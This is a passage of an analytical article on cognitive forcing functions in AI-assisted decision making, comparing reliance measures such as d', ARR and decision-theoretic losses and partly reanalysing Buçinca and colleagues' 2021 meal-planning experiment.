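# Does Cognitive Forcing Help People Tell Good AI Advice from Bad, or Only Make Them Accept Less of It?

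## What cognitive forcing is and the two ways it can change behaviour

In AI-assisted decision making, a person sees an AI system's recommendation and makes the final decision. A doctor may read a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer may see a predicted risk of default before approving a loan. People often accept the system's mistakes along with its good advice. A cognitive forcing function ("forcing" for short) is an interface step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick judgement and prompts deliberate thought. For example, the interface may withhold the AI's suggestion until the person has answered, or make her wait for it. Designers add such steps mainly to stop people accepting bad advice, and experiments often find that people then accept less of it. This may be because forcing makes people better at telling bad advice from good, or because it makes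 them less willing to accept any advice.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, sorts cases by whether the advice is right and whether the user accepts it. Appropriate reliance covers the other two cases, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

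Two rates describe how a user responds to advice over many cases. The correct-acceptance rate, H, is the share of right advice she accepts, and the false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong advice she accepts. Both rates are 100% for a user who accepts every suggestion and zero for one who refuses every suggestion. Ideally, H would be 100% and F would be zero, but this requires a user who can always tell good advice from bad.

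These rates measure what people do, which can differ from what they feel. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) separate overreliance from trust because someone may have little faith in a system and still take its answer to save time. They trace overreliance and underreliance to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse tends to leave evidence, as when lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. With disuse, a person loses the benefit of advice she ignored, and often nobody notices.

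Both definitions classify a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right, which can penalise sensible decisions. Passi and colleagues relay an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the AI, she has acted sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Most research would still count that occasion as overreliance, because it scores decisions by outcome, as H and F do. Some overreliance is therefore expected when people use a good adviser that sometimes errs. A user can always reduce F to zero by ignoring all the advice.

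### Where forcing comes from and what forms it takes

Cognitive forcing comes from clinical diagnosis. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the physician Pat Croskerry argued that emergency doctors could learn to monitor their own reasoning to prevent diagnostic errors. Checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the habit of ruling out an alternative diagnosis are similar strategies. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the approach to AI advice.

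Designers had hoped that an explanation beside each suggestion would let people see where the AI's reasoning had gone wrong, but the results were disappointing. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely study each explanation, because that takes effort, and instead form a general impression of how competent the system is. They drew on dual-process theory, the view in psychology that people mostly think in a fast, habitual mode and only occasionally switch to a slow, effortful one. A forcing step is meant to trigger that switch.

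Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, place forcing functions on a scale of strength. At the strong end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium from its wards so that nobody there can give it by mistake. At the weak end, a rule or reminder only encourages the better choice. The steps in AI interfaces fall somewhere between. An interface can make a person wait thirty seconds or type an answer, though it cannot make them think.

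In a commit-first design, people record an answer before seeing the AI's advice and may then change it. This keeps the advice from anchoring them, or becoming the starting point for their own thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also expected that a clash between a person's answer and the AI's would make the person curious about the reasons.

Other designs impose a delay. Buçinca and colleagues told users for 30 seconds that the AI was processing an image, on the theory that users would form their own guess while they waited. The purpose of a delay can depend on when it occurs. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a ten-second pause before the advice, with a message that the AI is thinking, which the researchers hoped would correct underreliance in users with too little trust. It also describes a ten-second pause between the advice and the decision, which they hoped would restrain users with too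 much trust. The length of the delay matters too. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an inverted U in earlier work, in which users skim when there is too little friction and are needlessly burdened when there is too much.

On-demand advice stays hidden until the person clicks to see it. Buçinca and colleagues regarded this as a light form of forcing, and there is some evidence that people resist advice they did not ask for when it contradicts their first idea. But a person who seldom clicks will seldom take the advice, whether it is good or bad.

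Prompts ask the person to reason about the advice. Passi and colleagues imagine a chatbot's claim that technology stocks bring the highest returns, next to a question about when they might not. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) mentions versions in which users must consider alternatives or give reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The wording probably matters. Asking only how the advice could fail invites doubt about every suggestion, including the right ones, while asking for reasons to accept or reject it favours neither choice.

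Most of these steps end at a fixed point, when the time runs out or the person submits something. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a newer design called Engage-to-Unlock, which gradually unlocks the functions of a generative AI tool as the user works on the task.

Passi and colleagues also count self-critiques, in which the AI points out flaws in its own output, as forcing. Unlike a pause, a critique gives the user new evidence about the advice. If people judge better after reading a critique, the evidence may be the reason, so a test of forcing itself needs steps that add time or effort without changing the information users have.

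### Three possible effects

**Better use of knowledge.** A person may know enough to catch an error but accept it anyway, because the suggestion looked finished and she did not compare it with what she knew. Buçinca and colleagues found signs of such unused knowledge. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who worked without it did better than people who saw its advice. If forcing makes people use what they know, they will notice a conflict when the advice is wrong and reject it, and they will accept correct advice as before. F then falls and H stays the same. H might even rise a little if a second look persuades some people to accept good advice they would have dismissed. However, the comparison with people who had no AI shows only that the knowledge exists, not whether forcing leads people to use it when they need it.

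**Lower acceptance of everything.** Forcing can make a person more reluctant to accept advice in general without helping her judge any particular suggestion. A prompt about possible errors may make her generally suspicious, she may want to stand by an answer she has already recorded, or the extra step may make the advice seem more trouble than it is worth. Passi and colleagues warn that forcing can tip people into underreliance because it adds to their mental load and can lower their opinion of the AI's output. H and F then both fall, though not necessarily by the same amount.

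A forcing step produces **no change** in H or F if people just click through it. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, found something similar in a randomised trial with doctors and medical students. Participants worked through ten written cases designed to trigger common biases. After each case, half of them had to complete an on-screen checklist under the mnemonic SLOW, which asked, among other things, whether they were sure and what the opposite answer or the worst case would be. The checklist group got 2.8 cases right on average, and the control group got 3.1. The checklist group also took no significantly longer (about 1,470 seconds against 1,360), and O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether people had simply clicked through the checklist.

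The trial involved no AI and had 76 participants instead of the planned 168. Even so, the upper limit of the confidence interval is a gain of less than half a case in ten. Twenty other students and doctors talked through the cases aloud, most of them with the tool, and the researchers judged from these sessions that it made people more thoughtful. So an impression of more careful thinking, whether the user's or the observer's, is poor evidence that decisions have improved.

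Other medical research also gives reason for modest expectations. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies and found small improvements in diagnostic accuracy. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed success for forcing strategies, as one checklist helped medical students diagnose cases but one training course did not.

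### Why motivation is not enough

Forcing can help people tell right advice from wrong only if they have some way to check it. If nothing a user knows or sees on the screen bears on whether a suggestion is right, her acceptance cannot depend on the quality of the advice. Over many cases, she will accept right and wrong advice at the same rate, so H equals F. If she accepts 80% of all suggestions and forcing makes her wary enough to accept only 48%, her overreliance drops by 32 percentage points, but so does her acceptance of right advice. It is natural to expect forcing to work best for people high in Need for Cognition, the psychological term for enjoyment of effortful thinking, because they will use the pause to think. But if they cannot check the advice, thinking harder can only move the two rates together.

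Croskerry and colleagues similarly argue that doctors' success in correcting a first impression depends on their prior knowledge and experience as well as their disposition to think. Passi and colleagues note that experts may know enough to check an AI's output, whereas novices need help. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped people with a high Need for Cognition more, but these people were also better at the task in general, so ability rather than motivation may explain part of the difference.

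The form of the advice matters too. Fok and Weld describe an AI that answers whether there is a path through a maze. If it only says "yes", the user has to solve the maze herself to check the answer, but if it draws the route, she can confirm it in a moment. A ten-second pause might give her plenty of time to check the route but be no help with the bare answer.

### One hundred cases

Suppose an AI gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 75. Users A and B each accept 70 of the 75 right suggestions and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. The designers then add a forcing step, and the two users respond differently.

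| | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before forcing | 70 | 20 | 93% | 80% |
| User A, after forcing | 70 | 12 | 93% | 48% |
| User B, after forcing | 55 | 12 | 73% | 48% |

User A rejects eight more wrong suggestions and no more right ones, as we would expect from better use of knowledge. User B rejects as many wrong suggestions as User A but also rejects 15 right ones that he used to accept, so his underreliance rises from 5 cases to 20. How much that hurts him depends on the answers he gives instead, since he may get some of those cases right by himself.

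On the usual measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, d' = z(H) − z(F), B tells right advice from wrong almost exactly as well as he did before. His acceptance of wrong advice (F) fell by 32 points and his acceptance of right advice (H) by only 20, but reluctance by itself can cut F by more than H. A person who grows more reluctant starts by refusing the suggestions that already looked doubtful, and if he had any feel for quality to begin with, a disproportionate share of those are wrong.

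An experimenter who reports only overreliance would report the same fall for both users, from 80% to 48%. Averaging across participants can also hide the difference. If half respond like A and half like B, the average H is 83%, a moderate loss that describes neither group. To tell A from B, the experimenter also has to report H for each person, which requires enough cases of right advice to measure it.

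## How to tell better discrimination from lower acceptance

After measuring H and F for each user, an experimenter still has to decide whether the changes in them show better judgement. User A's result is easy to interpret. User B's H and F both fell, so the answer depends on how far H would have fallen in someone who simply accepted less advice. Researchers use several measures to decide this, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

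### Switching and staying: RAIR, RSR and ARR

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, objected to the common practice of counting how often people's final answers match right advice and depart from wrong advice. If a doctor suspects cancer, the AI suggests it too and she then diagnoses it, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI. Likewise, a doctor who misses a cancer after wrong advice may have dropped a correct diagnosis because of the advice, or she may have been about to miss the cancer anyway, and those failures are ethically very different.

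Their remedy comes from research on human advisers. Participants answer, see the advice and then answer again, and the researchers count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed. This gives two rates, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out as follows:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) starts from the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person's final answer was right.
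- Relative self-reliance (RSR) starts from the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person's final answer was still right.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives 1 as the ideal value for both RAIR and RSR. In a yes-or-no task, one side must be right whenever a person and an AI disagree, so RAIR equals H and RSR equals 1 − F. With more options, both can be wrong, so RSR can differ from 1 − F. If a person picks A, the AI suggests B and the truth is C, switching to B counts as accepting wrong advice and raises F, but RSR stays the same because the person had no right answer to give up.

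Suppose the 100 cases in the earlier example come from a longer series of yes-or-no questions, and the user and the AI disagreed on all 100. Before forcing, each user has a RAIR of 93% and an RSR of 20%. After forcing, User B's RAIR falls to 73% and his RSR rises to 52%, so he accepts good advice less often and rejects bad advice more often.

Schemmer and colleagues keep the two rates separate. Ibrahim and colleagues list studies that combine them into a single number, either by adding or by dividing. The sum of User B's two rates rises from 113 points to 125. The ratio, which Ibrahim and colleagues credit to Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), is the appropriate reliance ratio (ARR), or H divided by F among disagreements. An ARR of 1 means that a person accepts right and wrong advice equally readily. User B's ARR rises from 1.17 to 1.53, so forcing has improved his judgement by both measures.

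The ratio can mislead when F is very high or very low. A user who accepts 80% of wrong advice can't score above 1.25 even if she accepts all the right advice, because H cannot exceed 100%. A user who accepts almost no advice can have a very high ratio because F is close to zero.

### A signal detection model of taking advice

Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a signal, such as a faint blip on a radar screen, from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to advice-taking, following a proposal by Langer and colleagues (2024). Right advice is the signal and wrong advice is the noise.

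In this model, the user forms an impression of how plausible each suggestion is. Right suggestions seem more plausible on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some right ones look odd, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right advice and one for wrong advice. The user sets a bar and accepts every suggestion that seems more plausible than that. H is the share of right advice above the bar, and F is the share of wrong advice above it.

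The function z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. For instance, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Two formulas then separate the user's ability from her readiness to accept:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Discrimination, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is zero if right and wrong advice look the same to her. The acceptance threshold, c, is the signed distance of her bar from the midpoint between the curves. She leans towards accepting advice when c is negative and towards rejecting it when c is positive.

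Before forcing, z(H) is 1.50 and z(F) is 0.84, so d' is 0.66 and c is −1.17. After forcing, User B's z(H) is 0.62 and his z(F) is −0.05, so d' is 0.67 and c is −0.29. He has become much less willing to accept suggestions, but his ability to tell right ones from wrong ones has hardly changed. The model predicts that, shown one right and one wrong suggestion side by side, he would find the right one more plausible about 68% of the time, both before and after forcing. User A would go from 68% to 86%.

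### Two ways of accepting less

ARR and d' give different results for User B because each fits a different account of how a user comes to accept less advice. User C, who starts out the same as A and B, illustrates the other account. After forcing, C ignores the advice in 40 of the 100 cases, chosen at random, perhaps because the advice now takes an extra click to open. In the other 60 cases, C behaves exactly as before, accepting 42 of the 45 right suggestions and 12 of the 15 wrong ones.

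| | H (RAIR) | F | RSR | ARR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before forcing | 93% | 80% | 20% | 1.17 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| User A | 93% | 48% | 52% | 1.94 | 1.55 | −0.73 |
| User B | 73% | 48% | 52% | 1.53 | 0.67 | −0.29 |
| User C | 56% | 48% | 52% | 1.17 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

All three users have the same F and the same RSR, so neither measure distinguishes them. User B's ARR has improved, but their d' has not. User C ignores advice at random, which shrinks H and F by the same proportion, so C's ARR stays at 1.17 while d' drops from 0.66 to 0.20.

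The right baseline for "no improvement" therefore depends on how people come to accept less advice. A prompt about possible errors probably works as it does on User B, by making the person stricter with every suggestion she reads. On-demand advice could work as it does on User C, since people must decide whether to click before they know what the advice is. Experimenters can partly check this by logging clicks and calculating H and F for only the suggestions a person opened, which shows how she judges the advice she sees. Alternatively, they can ask participants to rate how plausible each suggestion seems, then calculate H and F for several different bars to see whether forcing moved the curves or only the bar.

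A rise in d' is stronger evidence of better discrimination than a rise in ARR. Becoming stricter leaves d' unchanged, ignoring advice at random lowers it, and no mixture of the two can raise it. ARR, however, rises whenever a user with even a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong becomes stricter. For example, a user with the original d' of 0.66 who became so strict that she accepted only 5% of wrong advice would accept about 16% of right advice, and her ARR would be above 3. A fall in d' is weak evidence that forcing has damaged anyone's judgement, because ignoring advice at random also lowers d'.

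A fall in H does not rule out better judgement either. Suppose that before forcing, the user accepted 60 of the 100 suggestions without reading them. Of the 40 she read, she accepted 25 of the 30 right ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Together with the 60 she didn't read, this gives the original 70 right and 20 wrong suggestions accepted. If a forcing step makes her read everything, and she judges the other 60 as accurately as she judged the 40, H falls to 83% and F to 50%. She now rejects more good advice than before, but d' has risen to 0.97 and ARR to 1.67. The improvement comes from using her knowledge on every suggestion, as the designers of forcing hope users will.

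### Why disagreements matter, and what it costs to count them

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of reliance measures, distinguishes three ways of classifying decisions. Its "traditional" view counts every case, and classes a case as overreliance if the person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the final decision are all wrong. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, leaves that case out because the AI changed nothing. The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, keeps all the cases but labels them by whether the AI's influence did harm or good.

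The choice makes a large difference to the numbers. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with about 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases it was right and disagreed with the person, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those cases. In 13% of all cases it was wrong and disagreed with the person, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those cases. Among disagreements, then, H was 34% and F was 20%.

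From these averages we can estimate what a study that counted every case would have found. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with them, their final answer matches right advice about 82% of the time and wrong advice about 55% of the time. For the same behaviour, c is then about −0.5 when every case is counted and about 0.6 when only disagreements are. A researcher using the first method would conclude that people take advice too readily, while one using the second would conclude that they are too reluctant to take it. An H from a study that counts all cases is therefore not comparable with a RAIR from a study that counts only disagreements, and the same goes for F and RSR.

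Counting disagreements also has a drawback, because the experimenter needs to know what the person would have answered alone. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) chose to study people who see the advice immediately. They point out that many real decisions include no separate human judgement beforehand, and that people who record a first guess may stick to it.

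The problem is worse for research on forcing, because recording an answer before seeing the advice is itself a forcing function. If an experimenter collects first answers from the control group to calculate RAIR and RSR, the control group has also been through a forcing function, and the comparison shows only the effect of any additional forcing.

Berger and colleagues describe a way round this for experiments in which one group works alone and another sees the advice from the start. For each question, they compare the share of people in each group who disagree with the AI. If 40% of unaided people disagree with a correct suggestion and only 10% of advised people do, disagreement has fallen by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, a correct-acceptance rate of 75%. The method doesn't need people's first answers, but it gives a rate for each question rather than for each person, so it cannot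 distinguish a group of similar people from a mixture of As and Bs.

The questions on which people and the AI disagree also differ between conditions. A forcing step that gives people more time may help them get the easy questions right on their own. The remaining disagreements would then be harder to judge than the control group's, and that alone might explain a lower d'.

### How much data d' needs

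Wrong advice that contradicts the person is rare when the AI is good. At the 13% rate in Berger and colleagues' datasets, a participant who answers 20 questions sees two or three such cases. With three cases, her F can only be 0, 33%, 67% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0 and 100%. Researchers often avoid infinite values by adding half a case to each count, but with so few cases the correction largely determines the result.

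Even 25 cases are too few to measure one person's discrimination precisely. User B accepted 12 of 25 wrong suggestions (48%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 68%. If we treat his H as exact, the corresponding interval for his d' is about 0.2 to 1.2. An experimenter with only User B's data could not tell whether forcing had hurt his discrimination, left it unchanged or nearly doubled it.

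Pooling everyone's cases gives more data, but it distorts d' when people have different thresholds. For example, two people could each have a d' of 2, one lenient, with an H of 98% and an F of 50%, and the other strict, with an H of 50% and an F of 2%. Their average H and F are 74% and 26%, which give a d' of 1.3. If a forcing step made everyone's threshold more alike, the pooled d' would rise even if nobody had become better at judging advice.

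The same intervention can also affect people in opposite ways. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice. Some first took a tutorial that showed them how well they were doing. After the tutorial, people who had overestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately, while those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately.

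The formula for d' also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. That may be false for an AI whose errors range from absurd to undetectable, because impressions of its wrong advice would vary more than impressions of its right advice. If the wrong-advice curve is 25% wider, a user who only raises her bar for accepting advice, so that F falls from 80% to 48%, will appear to lose about 0.2 in d'. If the right-advice curve is wider, her d' will appear to rise. Unequal widths could therefore explain a small change in d', but a difference in width on this scale could not explain User A's rise of 0.9.

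Regression allows a similar test that uses every participant's data at once. The experimenter estimates how much an intervention changes the odds of accepting right advice and the odds of accepting wrong advice, and tests whether the two changes differ. If they do not, the intervention has only moved the threshold for accepting advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a test for explanations shown beside AI advice based on more than one kind of data. The explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they did not change the acceptance of right and wrong advice by detectably different amounts (p = .387), and people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. The researchers warn against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations help people tell right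 advice from wrong. The test was not precise enough to show that the two changes were equal, though, so a modest improvement in discrimination remains possible.

### Measuring reliance by lost payoff

ARR and d' count all mistakes equally. But ignoring an AI matters little when the person is about as likely to be right as the AI, and a lot when the AI is much more likely to be right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures reliance by the payoff people lose, whether in points, money or accuracy.

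They treat the final decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when the two differ. They then calculate two scores. The rational baseline is the score she would get by always following the AI or always keeping her own answer, whichever scores higher. The rational benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the likelier one. The gap between the two scores is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

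Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If an AI outperforms the person and makes only random errors, the ideal decision-maker always follows it and scores no higher than the baseline.

To explain why a person falls short of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues add a third score, that of an ideal decision-maker who must accept the same share of the AI's answers as the person does but can choose which ones. The gap between the benchmark and this score is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few answers overall. The gap between this score and the person's own is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong answers. They divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, so a loss of 1 equals everything the person could have gained by choosing case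 by case.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree in 100 yes-or-no cases, each worth one point. The AI is right in 90% of the 60 familiar cases and 40% of the 40 unusual ones.

- Always following the AI earns 70 points and always following oneself earns 30, so the baseline is 70.
- The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in familiar cases and the person in unusual ones. This earns 78 points, so the gap is 8 and the ideal reliance level is 60%.
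- A person who accepts 80% of the suggestions, with no regard to which kind of case it is, earns 62 points. The best possible score at that reliance level is 74.
- Her reliance loss is (78 − 74)/8, or 0.5, and her discrimination loss is (74 − 62)/8, or 1.5. They add up to more than 1 because she does worse than the baseline.

If a forcing step then lowers her acceptance to 60%, still regardless of the kind of case, her reliance level is ideal and her reliance loss is zero. But her score drops to 54 and her discrimination loss doubles to 3. Her d' is zero before and after, since she never distinguished good advice from bad. Discrimination loss can rise without any change in her ability, because she now rejects advice more often without being able to tell which advice is bad. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that steps to reduce one of the losses will probably affect the other.

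This framework also changes the meaning of overreliance. Guo and colleagues say a person overrelies when she relies on the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, so the term describes her behavior over many cases rather than a single decision. By their definition, someone who follows a much better adviser and is occasionally misled is not overrelying, which fits Fok and Weld's example of the nearly perfect AI.

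The benchmark is difficult to estimate because the ideal decision-maker needs to know how often the AI is right in each kind of case, and an experiment may contain only a few observations of any one kind. Guo and colleagues' main method treats the frequencies in the data as the true ones, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the answers in advance. This gives an upper limit on the benchmark and exaggerates how much discrimination people lack. As a check, they also grouped similar cases and estimated the AI's accuracy within each group, which gives a lower limit.

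### The Bansal reanalysis

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. The most useful one for judging what forcing could achieve is by Bansal and colleagues (2021), who asked whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. They chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that neither was the obvious one to follow. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation. Others also saw explanations of its top answer, its top two answers, or either one or two answers depending on how confident the AI was.

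Bansal and colleagues found that people with AI advice did better than either people or AI alone, but that adding explanations did not improve their performance. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much, which would suggest that people needed to be more sceptical.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of the experiment that used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In every condition people accepted more of the AI's answers than the ideal decision-maker would have, but the resulting reliance loss was close to zero. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, because people accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. With the grouped cases, reliance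 loss was modest and discrimination loss was still the main source of the shortfall, so the finding does not depend on the generous benchmark.

The reliance loss may be small because each question had four options. When a person and the AI disagree, both may be wrong, and then it makes no difference whose answer the person picks. Because this loss was small, a forcing step that only made these participants accept less advice could have recovered very little of what they were losing. To help them much, it would have had to change which answers they accepted. Guo and colleagues suggest forcing for people who know how accurate the AI is in general but lack the motivation to work through the case in front of them. If they are right, successful forcing should lower the discrimination loss.

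Applying the framework also showed a design problem in another of the three experiments, in which Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. According to Berger and colleagues, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that even an ideal decision-maker could do only slightly better than always following the AI. Forcing can therefore hardly help on such a task, however well it works. Of the displays Lai and Tan tried, stating the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, and a similar reliance loss.

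### What studies report

Few experiments report enough to apply any of these tests fully. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments with people that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found 22, most from 2023 to 2025. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, which can change even if discrimination doesn't. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by making people accept more advice. Thirteen report overreliance and only eight report underreliance. Ten report RAIR and nine RSR. The review's list of measures includes neither d' nor c.

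In twenty of the experiments, people decide in more than one step, usually before and after seeing the advice, so the first answers that RAIR and RSR require are now common. Answering before seeing the advice is a mild form of forcing, so much of this evidence comes from participants who had already been through it.

Overreliance can also be calculated in different ways. The review divides the number of times a person abandoned a right answer for wrong advice by the number of all disagreements, including those in which the advice was right. By that formula, User B's overreliance falls from 20% to 12% rather than from 80% to 48%. It would also fall if the AI made fewer mistakes, even if the user's behaviour stayed the same.

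All of these measures assume that advice is either right or wrong and that people either accept it or reject it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language models, because a reply may be partly right and a user may keep only some of it. They suggest measuring how much of the reply remains in the user's final text, or whether the user achieved their goal. These measures may describe reliance better, but they don't provide the H and F needed to calculate d'.

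Five of the 13 experiments that report overreliance do not report underreliance, according to the review's coding. One of the five is Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 experiment on forcing.

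## The 2021 meal-planning experiment

Buçinca and colleagues reported how often participants accepted wrong advice but not how often they accepted right advice. Their other figures allow a rough estimate of the missing rate. Based on both rates, forcing seems to have helped people judge the advice in one part of the task and only to have made them slightly more reluctant to take it in the other.

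### The task

Participants saw photographs of meals and had to make each meal lower in carbohydrates. They first had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, some of which were not on the plate. They then had to pick a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, again from about ten options. Buçinca and colleagues scored the first choice separately, as carbohydrate source detection ("detection"), and also scored the whole decision, which was correct only if both choices were the best available. Random guessing would be correct about 10% of the time for detection and 1% for the whole decision.

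The researchers scripted the AI instead of training a real one, so that they could control how often it made mistakes and of what kind. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of questions. In the others it failed to recognise the carbohydrate-rich food and suggested replacing the ingredient that ranked second in carbohydrates, which never had many. With a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, for instance, it might overlook the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

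A careful person could catch this kind of mistake. The interface listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so she could compare the list with the picture and see that the rice was missing. She might also know that rice has more carbohydrates than broccoli.

Participants had much less information for the second choice, the replacement, because a formula determined the best one. The researchers used a database of flavour molecules to measure the similarity of two foods as the number of molecules they share divided by the number found in either. They ranked replacements by the harmonic mean of this similarity and the reduction in carbohydrates, an average that is high only if both numbers are high. A replacement that cuts carbohydrates by 80% but has a flavour similarity of 20% scores 32%, while one with 50% on both scores 50%. Nobody could work out this ranking by thinking harder about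 the meal. The AI displayed the flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction for its top four replacements, but only for the ingredient it suggested replacing. So a person who correctly rejected its choice of ingredient had to find the best replacement without its help.

### The designs and the participants

The experiment compared six conditions. One group worked with no AI. Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one also stated the AI's confidence when it was low. The other three were the forcing designs introduced earlier: on-demand advice, a commit-first design that the researchers called "update", and a 30-second wait before the suggestion appeared.

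All three forcing designs showed the same suggestion and explanation as the plain design, so they differed from it only in when and how people saw the advice.

The researchers recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid each person $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work and gave a $3 bonus to the best performer in each of three batches. They excluded 49 people who had chosen an ingredient that was not on the plate in more than 55% of questions, all of whom had scored zero. They also excluded 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report, which left 199 people.

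Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. Each block began with a practice question, and three of the 12 scored questions came with wrong advice.

### What the tables report

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the two plain designs or among the three forcing designs, so they pooled the results within each group. The table gives the average scores, adjusted for differences between participants.

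| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Detection correct, wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole decision correct, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole decision correct, wrong advice | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient and its top replacement | – | 30% | 26% |

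Forcing improved people's decisions when the AI was wrong, as the researchers had predicted. Correct detection rose from 8% to 27%, and acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48% (p = .003). But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy people lost to the wrong advice.

They had also predicted that forcing would therefore improve performance over all the questions, but it did not. With forcing, detection was one percentage point better and the whole decision was two points worse, and neither difference was significant. People with AI advice did better than people without it under both kinds of design, but worse than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

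The paper's main finding, that forcing reduced overreliance, depends on the detection score. On the whole-decision score, the fall from 30% to 26% was not significant. The two scores also define overreliance differently. A person who replaced the broccoli, as the AI suggested, but chose the AI's second-best substitute had followed bad advice on the main question. The whole-decision score counts this as the person's own error rather than as overreliance, which helps explain why it classifies about two-thirds of answers under wrong advice as people's own errors for both kinds of design.

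Encouragingly, when the AI's advice was wrong, the share of people who accepted it was 16 points lower with forcing, and the share who chose the correct ingredient was 19 points higher. The share who chose some other wrong ingredient hardly changed (27% with plain explanations, 26% with forcing). If forcing had made people reject suggestions at random and fall back on their own answers, only about half of those answers should have been right, since people with no AI were right 49% of the time. The extra rejections seem to have come mostly from people who knew the answer. Either better judgement or greater strictness could explain this, and how often people accepted right advice can help separate the two.

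### Recovering the missing half

When the AI is right, accepting its advice and giving the correct answer are the same thing, so H is simply people's accuracy on those questions. The tables do not give this figure, but we can calculate it. Nine of the 12 scored questions in each block had right advice and three had wrong advice, so

accuracy on all questions = ¾ × accuracy under right advice + ¼ × accuracy under wrong advice.

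For detection, this gives (56% − ¼ × 8%) / ¾, or 72%, with plain explanations and 67% with forcing. For the whole decision, it gives 46% with plain explanations and 41% with forcing. The paper does report F, so we can then calculate d' and c, where a higher c means people accept less.

| | H (recovered) | F (published) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, plain explanations | 72% | 64% | 0.22 | −0.47 |
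| Detection, forcing | 67% | 48% | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Whole decision, plain explanations | 46% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
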